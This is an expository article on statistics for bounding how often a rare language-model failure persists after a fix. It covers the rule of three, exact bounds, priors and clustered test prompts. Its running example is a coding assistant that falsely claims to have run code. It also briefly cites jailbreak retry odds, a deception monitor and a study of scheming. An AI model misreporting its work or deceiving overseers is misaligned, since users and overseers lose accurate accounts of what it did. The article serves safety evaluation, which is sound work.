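# Estimating how often a rare AI failure remains after a behavioral fix

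## What a residual failure rate is

The residual failure rate, or residual rate, is the probability that a request produces a failure after a behavioral fix. Developers of language models (the programs behind chat and coding assistants) often find that a trained model does something they do not want, such as flattering its users or answering a request it should refuse. They usually respond with a behavioral fix, which is a change to the model, most often further training, meant to stop that one behavior. They then test the model on new prompts and count failures, meaning responses that still show the behavior. After a good fix the count is small and often zero. But a test covers a few thousand prompts, while a popular model may answer millions of requests a day, so the developer still needs to know the residual rate.

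A coding assistant, for example, might sometimes say that it has run the user's code when it has not. Before the fix, 5% of its test responses contain this false claim. The developer retrains the model, writes 3,000 new test prompts, samples one response to each and finds no false claims. The assistant will then receive one million coding requests a day in which the claim could come up. At the old rate, it would make about 50,000 false claims a day. After the fix, the number could be anything from zero to roughly 1,000, because a test of this size would still find no false claims about 5% of the time if the true rate were one in 1,000. Statisticians call the general version of this limit the rule of three.

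### Four choices behind the number

A model's failure rate is defined only once someone has specified what counts as a failure, who judges it, what unit is being counted, which prompts the rate covers, and how the model samples its responses. The same model can have a different rate if any of these changes.

The judge is the person, program or model that classifies each response. It must decide, for example, whether "this works" counts as a claim to have run the code, or whether only "I ran this" does. Experts disagree about such cases. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who scored ChatGPT's responses to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Automated judges disagree too. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single-author preprint, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to small open models under 20 combinations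 of sampling settings and measured the share of requests whose label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) changed across those combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 32% with one judge model and 27.3% with another. If a judge returns a score, the tester also has to choose a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge with scores from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

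A judge that runs the code can also mislead, and this matters more at lower failure rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, counted failures on a programming task whose security test was meant to catch programs that load a file unsafely. At two stages of the fix, they found 5 failures in 50,000 responses and 8 in 100,000. The counts were accurate for the test as written, but all 13 programs used the safe loader. They failed because they did not catch an error that the malicious file triggered.

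Next comes the unit: a response, a whole conversation, or an agent run (a task in which the model takes many steps on its own). If each response fails independently with probability one in 10,000, a conversation of 20 responses contains a failure 0.2% of the time and an agent run of 500 steps does so nearly 5% of the time. Attackers who retry a request change the unit in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) works the case of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time per attempt: the chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 400, though the model is no weaker on any single attempt. The gap shows up in ordinary usage data too. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Those figures describe users' distress, not failures by the model, but a sevenfold difference from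 the choice of unit would distort a failure rate just as badly.)

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. The test distribution is the population from which the tester draws prompts, and the deployment distribution is the population of requests the model receives in use. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI scored its updated model as compliant 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. The remaining 8% should not be read as the residual rate for ordinary users, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A badly chosen prompt set can also lead testers to count responses that are not failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier study that reported attack success above 80% on prompts about political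 activities. It argues that the prompts do not properly represent requests a model ought to refuse, so answering them is poor evidence of a safety failure.

Finally, the failure rate depends on the sampling settings. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Larsen varied only the random seed and found that 5.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B changed label at temperature zero and 23.6% did at temperature 1.0. But a higher temperature does not always mean more failures. The rate of full compliance was lowest at 1.0, perhaps because the text became less coherent. A test at temperature zero therefore does not measure the failure rate of a product that runs at 1.0.

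With these choices made, the definition is short. Let x be a prompt and let q(x) be the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure. This is the per-prompt failure probability, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the elicitation probability and Angell and colleagues call query risk. The residual rate p is the average of q(x) over the stated distribution of prompts:

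p = E[q(x)], with x drawn from that distribution.

The 3,000 prompts in the example are "new", and testers often call such a test out-of-distribution. Here the term means that the test prompts are unlike those the developer used to make the fix. If the retraining used short questions about Python, the test might use long debugging sessions in other languages, to catch a model that has learned the right response only for the kind of prompt it trained on. The test prompts can differ from the training prompts a little or a lot. Reichherzer and colleagues trained their short-code fixes on prompts that exclude the exact prompt they tested later, which is about the smallest difference that fits the term. A prompt can also be new to the fix yet look nothing like what users send, so an out-of-distribution test doesn't necessarily show how the model will behave in deployment.

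### From a rate to a number of failures

Suppose the model receives N requests, each drawn independently from the deployment distribution. The expected number of failures is Np. Each request passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a residual failure rate of one in a million and one million requests a day, the expected number of failures is one per day. The chance of a day with no failures is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Some days have two or three. Over a week, the expected number is seven and the chance of at least one failure is 99.9%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote but replace 1 − (1 − p)^N with Np, which gives a probability of one. This approximation is accurate only when Np is far below one.

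Which of the two quantities matters more depends on the harm. For false claims about running code, a developer mostly cares about Np, because each false claim wastes some of a user's time. For instructions to make a weapon, a single failure may be catastrophic, so the chance of at least one matters more. Both quantities increase with scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day.

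### A few bad prompts, or many slightly bad ones

Because p is an average over prompts, very different models can have the same value of p. In one model, one request in every million might trigger the false claim every time while the others never do, a pattern we call concentrated failures. In another, every request might trigger the claim with probability one in a million, which we call diffuse failures.

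| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Residual rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected failures in one million requests | 1 | 1 |
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 100% | 1 in a million |
| Result of sending the worst prompt 1,000 times | 1,000 failures | 0.1% chance of any failure |
| Chance that a test of 3,000 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each, finds a failure | 0.3% | 95% |

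When requests are independent, the two models look the same in the daily failure count. But a user who stumbles on the bad prompt in the concentrated model can reproduce the failure at will and share the prompt with others. Repeated prompts also violate the formula's independence assumption. If the day's million requests were 10,000 different prompts sent 100 times each, the concentrated model would still average one failure a day, but it would have none on about 99% of days and at least 100 on each of the rest.

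The last row of the table matters for how a developer spends a testing budget. Sampling extra responses to the same 3,000 prompts works well for finding diffuse failures but hardly improves the chance of finding concentrated ones. Testing three million different prompts once each would find either kind 95% of the time.

Real models seem to have both. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it answered once at temperature zero. After 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response, so most of the requests that had looked safe had a small but nonzero failure probability. The corresponding figure for Olmo 3 7B was only 17.9%. They also had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. On Qwen2.5 7B, one question about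 spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of 0.0002. Its worst rewording, which a user would regard as the same question, had a probability of 0.45, more than 2,000 times as high.

A developer also can't rule out failures by checking that each prompt has a low failure rate. Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They computed the chance that at least one of N requests succeeds, 1 − (1 − q(x₁))(1 − q(x₂))…(1 − q(x_N)), and found that it can be high even when every q(x) is low.

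### What it costs to measure the rate by counting

The most basic way to estimate p is simple sampling, which means drawing n prompts as they normally occur, sampling one response to each, and dividing the number of failures by n. Statisticians assess an estimate by its bias, which is how far the average of the results over many repetitions of the test is from p, and its variance, which measures how widely those results scatter. Simple sampling has no bias because each response counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so each has expected value p, and so does their average.

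Variance is where the trouble starts. A single 0-or-1 outcome has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the typical size of the miss. For a rare failure the useful comparison is with p itself, since a miss of 0.001 is trivial when p is 5% and hopeless when p is one in a million. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

e = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

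Squaring both sides and solving for n gives n ≈ 1/(p e²). *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) derives this result for failures of bridges, aircraft and other engineered systems. Since np is the expected number of failures in the test, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, however many trials that takes.

| True rate | Failures per day in one million requests | Expected failures in a 3,000-prompt test | Prompts needed for 10% relative error |
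|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 150 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.3 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.003 | 100 million |

A test of 3,000 prompts was large enough to measure the model before the fix, but a successful fix makes failures too rare for the same test to measure well. Suppose the true rate afterwards is one in 10,000. About 74% of such tests would then return an estimate of zero, and the rest would return at least 1 in 3,000, which is more than three times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but no single test can produce one close to the true rate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats an estimate of zero as a substantial error even when p is small, because it is off by 100% of p.

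Reichherzer and colleagues put it as "zero is not a rate". In their main example, they fine-tuned the model Qwen3 8B to compare secret tokens in a way that does not leak information through timing. Two thousand responses from the original model typically contained no failures, and neither did 2,000 from the fine-tuned one, so a tester who sampled that many from each could not tell whether the fix had helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand responses in total. Of 49 such targets, all of which showed failures in larger samples, 30 showed none in 1,024 responses.

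The same arithmetic applies to published evaluations. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, enough to estimate the rate of flags with a relative error of about 8%. They also cite a study of training against scheming that found no cases of one misbehavior in 2,800 runs, which shows only that the rate is low. Fewer samples are needed if a larger error is acceptable. Liu and colleagues suggest around a million samples for an event with probability one in 100,000, which gives ten expected failures and a relative error of about 32%.

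The great strength of simple sampling is that its accuracy, as Beck and Zuev point out, does not depend on the shape of the set of failures, so the tester needs no theory of which prompts or responses go wrong. A method that reaches the same accuracy with fewer samples usually relies on knowledge of where failures occur or on an assumption about how quickly they become rarer.

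## What zero or a few failures in a test can show

A test with no failures gives a poor estimate of the residual failure rate, but it is evidence against a high rate, because a model that failed often would be very unlikely to get through 3,000 prompts without a failure. Statisticians use this to compute an upper bound, which is the highest residual rate that the test does not rule out at a stated level of confidence.

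### The rule of three

At a residual rate of p, the chance that all n responses in a test pass is (1 − p)^n. For the coding assistant's 3,000 prompts, that is 22% when the true rate is one in 2,000, 5% when it is one in 1,000 and 0.2% when it is one in 500. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error looks for the rate at which a clean test would be exactly that unlikely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

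p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the test distribution and that the judge makes no mistakes. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, though Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also cite a 1981 paper by Louis. The approximation is good even for small tests. With 20 trials, it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 14%.

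Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. They found that the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

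For the coding assistant, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is where the earlier figure of up to 1,000 false claims a day comes from. The test gives the developer good evidence that the fix cut the old 5% rate at least fifty-fold, but no evidence of a larger reduction. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of prompts tested without a failure, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million such prompts.

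### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this assistant's rate is below 0.1%. If many developers each tested a model on 3,000 prompts and computed the bound in the same way, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rates were.

A hypothetical retraining method that never gets the failure rate below 0.2% shows why the two readings differ. A model retrained this way would get through a 3,000-prompt test without a failure only about once in 400 tries. Each time it did, the developer would report an upper bound of 0.1% and be wrong. The procedure for calculating the bound would still meet its 95% confidence level, because it would be wrong far less than 5% of the time overall. But it would be wrong for every clean result, and those are the results a developer is most likely to publish. A clean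 result would be surprising if the failure rate were high, but concluding that the rate is probably low also requires some view of which rates were plausible before the test.

Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a test with no failures, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot be below it, so the nominal 95% interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. The interval's upper end is about 3.7/n. For the same clean test on 3,000 prompts, one report could therefore give an upper bound of 0.12% from this interval and another could give 0.10% from a one-sided 95% bound, and both could be correct.

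### When the test finds one, two or three failures

The usual textbook interval takes the measured rate and adds a margin based on the bell curve. After a clean test that margin is zero, so the interval has no width at all. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method avoids this by using the exact probabilities of each count. If the test finds k failures, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur just 5% of the time:

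Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses fail. When k is zero only (1 − p)^n remains, which leads back to the rule of three. When n is large and p is small, the sum depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, λ = np:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!) = 0.05.

Solving this for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives λ = 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. Dividing by n gives the bounds.

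| Failures in 3,000 prompts | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | False claims a day at the bound | Prompts needed to bring the bound to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0/n = 0.10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.033% | 4.7/n = 0.16% | 1,580 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.067% | 6.3/n = 0.21% | 2,100 | 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 7.8/n = 0.26% | 2,580 | 7,750 |

A single failure raises the upper bound by a bit more than half, but it changes the lower bound more. After a clean test the rate might be zero, while after one failure the 95% lower bound is 1.7 in 100,000, or 17 false claims a day. The developer now knows that the product will have failures and can examine one.

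Adding the upper bounds from several tests can greatly overstate the total failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose the developer has fixed five separate behaviors, tested each on its own 3,000 prompts and found no failures. Adding five bounds of 0.1% suggests a total failure rate of up to 0.5%. But if all five rates really were 0.1%, the chance of five clean tests would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. The correct bound is the total failure rate at which all five tests would be clean 5% of the time, which is still about 0.1%.

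### Ruling out any failure at all

For a dangerous behavior, the developer may want to promise that the next N requests will probably contain no failure at all. Suppose "probably" means that the chance of any failure is at most 5%, so that (1 − p)^N must be at least 0.95. To claim this at 95% confidence, the tester needs the upper bound on p to be low enough. After n clean tests that bound satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Putting the two conditions together gives

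n ≥ N × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58N.

The test must therefore include about 58 times as many prompts as there are requests in the period it is meant to cover. Covering one day of the coding assistant's traffic, a million requests, would require 58 million clean prompts, and covering a year would require about 21 billion. A test of 3,000 clean prompts covers the next 51 requests, or between four and five seconds of use.

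The multiplier depends on how strong a promise the developer wants to make. Ruling out a chance of failure above 50% takes about 4.3N clean tests, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300N. A developer who tests on fewer prompts than the product will receive therefore cannot make either promise from the count alone.

### Telling two low rates apart

Sometimes a developer wants to compare two specific rates, for example to learn whether a second round of training halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% as intended. The developer can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate against the lower one before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio near 1 means that the test barely changes those odds.

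*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety benchmarks. It is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and Kaur calls the underlying mathematics elementary and not new. The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes all 520 with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%. For a model with a rate of 0.05%, the probability is 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%. A perfect score is therefore 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates would then give the higher one a 44% chance, only slightly below the original 50%.

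The coding assistant's larger test, with no failures in 3,000 prompts, better distinguishes the same two rates, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A clean result has a 5% chance at the higher rate and a 22% chance at the lower, so it reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 18%. If both rates are ten times lower, at one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 46%. The test is overwhelming evidence against the old 5% rate, at which a clean result would have a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, but it provides very little evidence about whether the new rate is low or very low.

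Kaur also works out how large a clean test must be. To multiply the odds by a factor τ when the lower rate is r times the higher rate p, the tester needs

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)).

If the rate is halved, r is 0.5. Shifting the odds tenfold then takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, about 4,600 when it is 0.1% and about 4.6 million when it is one in a million. The right τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator needs τ = 0.01, which takes about 910 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1% and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

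Kaur derives an impossibility result from this. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The mathematics is right, but 100,000 prompts looks low to me as a general limit on automated testing. Angell and colleagues drew about three million responses from a single small model, though from only 313 requests.

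#### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur's more surprising claim is that, above a rate one can calculate, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The calculation compares how far each result moves the odds, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Exactly one failure in n tests has probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so its likelihood ratio is 1/r times that of n − 1 clean responses. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this is 2 × 0.77, or 1.54. A failure therefore moves the odds further than a clean test, at 0.625 bits against 0.375. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about

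ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Converting the ratios into probabilities makes it easier to see what happens on each side of this point.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Chance of the higher rate after a clean test | Chance of the higher rate after exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

*Both columns start from a 50% chance and assume 520 prompts.*

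In the top two rows, a single failure also counts in favor of the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, the tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one is a good sign. Kaur points out that a single failure starts to favor the lower rate above twice the crossing rate, here 0.267%. The claim that a clean result "outweighs" a failure is therefore correct but easy to misread. At 1%, it means that zero failures are better news than one, though both are good news. The two results favor different rates, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only between 0.133% and 0.267%.

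The bottom row applies to the very rare failures that matter most at scale. In that row, a test with no failures barely changes the odds that the higher rate is the true one, while one failure roughly doubles them. A failure that the tester can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the behavior, which no number of clean responses can rule out.

The ratio also shows that a tester can learn more from each trial by using a procedure with a larger gap between the chance of a failure in an unsafe model and the chance in an acceptable one. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from individual prompts would take about 4,400 without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.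 The attackers' success rates are hypothetical, and measuring real ones requires reference models that the tester already knows to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt in light of the last response.

Comparing two models' failure rates by testing both takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures.

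### Starting from a prior belief

The developer wants to know the probability that tomorrow will go well, given that the test was clean. Bayesian statistics can give this probability if the developer first states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability of a clean test at rate p is (1 − p)^n. To turn this into a distribution, divide it by its integral from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The distribution after the test therefore has density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The next N requests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and averaging this over the new distribution gives

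P(no failure in the next N requests) = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

With n = 3,000 and N = one million, the chance that every request is clean is 3,001/1,003,001, or 0.3%. The developer should expect about 333 false claims on the first day. Roughly, n clean tests give a 50% chance that the next n requests are all clean, and a 95% chance takes about 19 clean tests for every request in use. The earlier calculation required 58 because it assumed the highest failure rate that the tests had not ruled out, while this one averages over all possible rates, weighted by the uniform prior.

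With the same model and test data, a different prior can change the answer from near-certain failure to near-certain success. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix is perfect, with a failure rate of exactly zero, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. A perfect fix would certainly pass the test, while an imperfect one would pass with an average probability of only 1/3,001. After the clean test, the probability of a perfect fix is 3,001/3,002, so the chance of no false claim on the first day is 99.97%.

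| Belief before the test | Chance of no false claim in the first million requests | Expected false claims that day |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 100% equally likely | 0.3% | 333 |
| Jeffreys prior (more weight near 0 and near 100%) | 5.5% | 167 |
| 50% perfect; otherwise all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely | 99.97% | 0.1 |
| 50% perfect; otherwise all rates from 0 to 0.1% equally likely | 76% | 68 |
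| 50% perfect; otherwise exactly one in 100,000 | 51% | 5 |

The high confidence in the third row comes from the implausible assumption that an imperfect fix is as likely to leave a failure rate above 50% as below it, even though the model failed only 5% of the time before the fix. A test with no failures easily rules out those high rates, which leaves nearly all the probability on a perfect fix. In the last two rows, an imperfect fix leaves a low failure rate, as one would expect after retraining. Such a fix often passes the test too, so a clean result is much weaker evidence that the fix is perfect.

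Whether the first day contains a failure depends on rates near one in a million, but any rate below one in 10,000 passes the test at least 74% of the time. Passing therefore barely changes how likely the developer should think those low rates are relative to one another. For a language model, a "perfect" fix means one that makes the failure rate too low to matter over the product's lifetime. The rate cannot be exactly zero at temperature 1.0 unless the product cuts off unlikely tokens, because the model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability.

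#### Can a neutral or informed prior settle it?

Winkler and colleagues show that no neutral prior is acceptable to everyone when the count is zero. Statisticians use several "noninformative" priors, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors in the table, and the choice among them matters a great deal after zero events, though it hardly matters in most problems. These symmetric priors also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which almost nobody believes about a rare event.

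Winkler and colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge, and illustrate this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye used in medical imaging causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. If none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has such a reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye. But suppose a doctor's best guess beforehand was that the new dye is as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. Fitting a standard curve called a beta distribution to these two judgments, then updating it with the results from the 167 patients, gives an expected risk of 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%.

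I think this is better than pretending to know nothing, but the fitted curve includes assumptions that the doctor never stated. Beta(0.042, 27.96) puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. Another curve could match the doctor's two judgments and put far less probability there. A developer who fits a prior to what is known about similar fixes faces the same problem. That knowledge usually concerns rates of one in 100 or one in 1,000, so the probability given to much lower rates depends on the shape of the chosen curve.

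Their paper does make a good case against using the upper bound for every purpose. The newborn daughter of one of its authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder comes out at about 2% using the rule of three for the false-positive rate, and about 5% using an average over the rates the authors considered plausible. The cautiously high bound on false positives made her result look less worrying than it should have. A bound is useful for stating how bad a rate could be, but someone who needs to weigh consequences or combine several probabilities usually wants the average over the whole distribution.

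### What engineers concluded about testing software

Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some systems were required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than three centuries.

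Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that ultrahigh dependability requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that a tester would need an impractical amount of testing, whether the tester treated the software as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs, or modeled its internal structure.

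AI developers often try to make failures rarer by adding a second model to check the first. Suppose a second model checks the coding assistant's responses, and each model fails on one request in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail together on one request in a million. But the two models may tend to fail on the same requests. If the checker misses half of the assistant's false claims, the combined rate is one in 2,000. Confirming that the combined rate is as low as one in a million requires testing for a one-in-a-million event, which is the problem the second model was supposed to avoid. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that, for backup systems in general, diversity surely helps, but it is very hard to say by how much.

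The same arithmetic applies to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Its highest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation. Supporting a claim to meet that level from an operating record alone takes about 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 460 million at 99%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

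Language model developers have a large advantage over aircraft developers because they can run many tests in parallel instead of waiting for flight hours to accumulate. At an assumed price of one cent per tested response, the three million clean tests needed for a bound of one in a million would cost $30,000, which a large company can afford if a program can judge the responses. The 58 million tests for one day without a failure would cost about $580,000, and the 21 billion for a year without one would cost over $200 million. The pessimism of the 1990s is therefore less warranted for moderately low failure rates, but it still fully applies to a promise that a heavily used model will never fail.

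Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful. They write that random testing, attacks by human testers and similar black-box methods "deliver very low confidence" when nobody understands in detail how the system works. They advise putting a guard around the model, a simpler component that checks the model's behavior and that engineers can verify thoroughly. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. The coding assistant is a good candidate because an ordinary program can check the session log to see whether the assistant ran any code. The program would still have to recognize when a response claims that the assistant ran code, which is hard because users can phrase requests and models can phrase claims in many different ways. A guard against a behavior such as flattery would have no comparable log to check.

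### Using the least favorable prior

If nobody can justify a complete prior, a developer can state only the beliefs that have some support, then find the prior consistent with them that gives the worst prediction. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

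The simplest version uses no test data. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most 0.1%, but has no view on how high it might be otherwise. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.1% if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%, slightly above the 5% rate before the fix. Almost all of this comes from the 5% chance that the expert is wrong, so lowering the expert's bound from 0.1% to one in a million would barely help. If the expert can also rule out any rate above the old 5%, the worst-case expected rate falls to about 0.35%. A careful safety claim therefore has to account for how high the failure rate could be if the expert is wrong.

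Suppose the developer who gives a 50% chance to a perfect fix no longer assumes that an imperfect fix could have any rate with equal probability. After a clean test, the estimated chance of a failure on the first day is highest if the other 50% all goes to a rate of about 6.5 failures per million requests. Much higher rates would probably have caused failures in the test, and much lower rates probably wouldn't cause one on the first day. A model that fails 6.5 times per million requests passes the 3,000-prompt test 98% of the time, and then gets through its first million requests without a failure only about 0.15% of the time.

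With this prior, the chance of a first day with no false claims is 50.6%. Before the test, the developer's belief in a perfect fix already guaranteed a chance of at least 50%, so the 3,000 clean prompts added only 0.6 percentage points. The same belief combined with an even spread over all other rates gave 99.97%. Nearly all of that extra confidence came from assuming the even spread, which the developer had no reason to believe.

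The least favorable prior is too pessimistic for anyone to actually believe, since there is no particular reason an imperfect fix would leave a failure rate of 6.5 in a million. It is useful for checking how much of a claim depends on the test and how much on unstated assumptions. Even by this standard, a larger test with one million clean prompts raises the guaranteed chance of a quiet first day to 83%. The initial 50% still needs support from outside the test, such as a record of how often similar fixes had no detectable failures in very large samples.

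## Correcting the count for related prompts, judge errors and repeated repairs

The upper bound of 0.1% assumes that the coding assistant's 3,000 prompts were independent, that the judge recognized every false claim, and that the developer tested only one retrained model. Few real tests meet all three conditions. Each violation raises the bound, and the developer can estimate by how much.

### Related prompts

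People rarely write 3,000 test prompts one at a time. Suppose the developer wrote 100 templates, such as "write a function in [language] that [does a task] and check that it works", and filled in each one 30 ways. If the assistant handles the first few variants of a template correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the thirtieth variant adds much less evidence than the first.

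Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They use the design effect, which Kish introduced in 1965 and which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size m, it is approximately

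D = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a second variant of a template fails if the first one did. Dividing the number of prompts by D gives the effective sample size. If r is 0.2, D is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 prompts count as about 441 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.7%.

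| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound | False claims a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1,224 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | 0.68% | 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |

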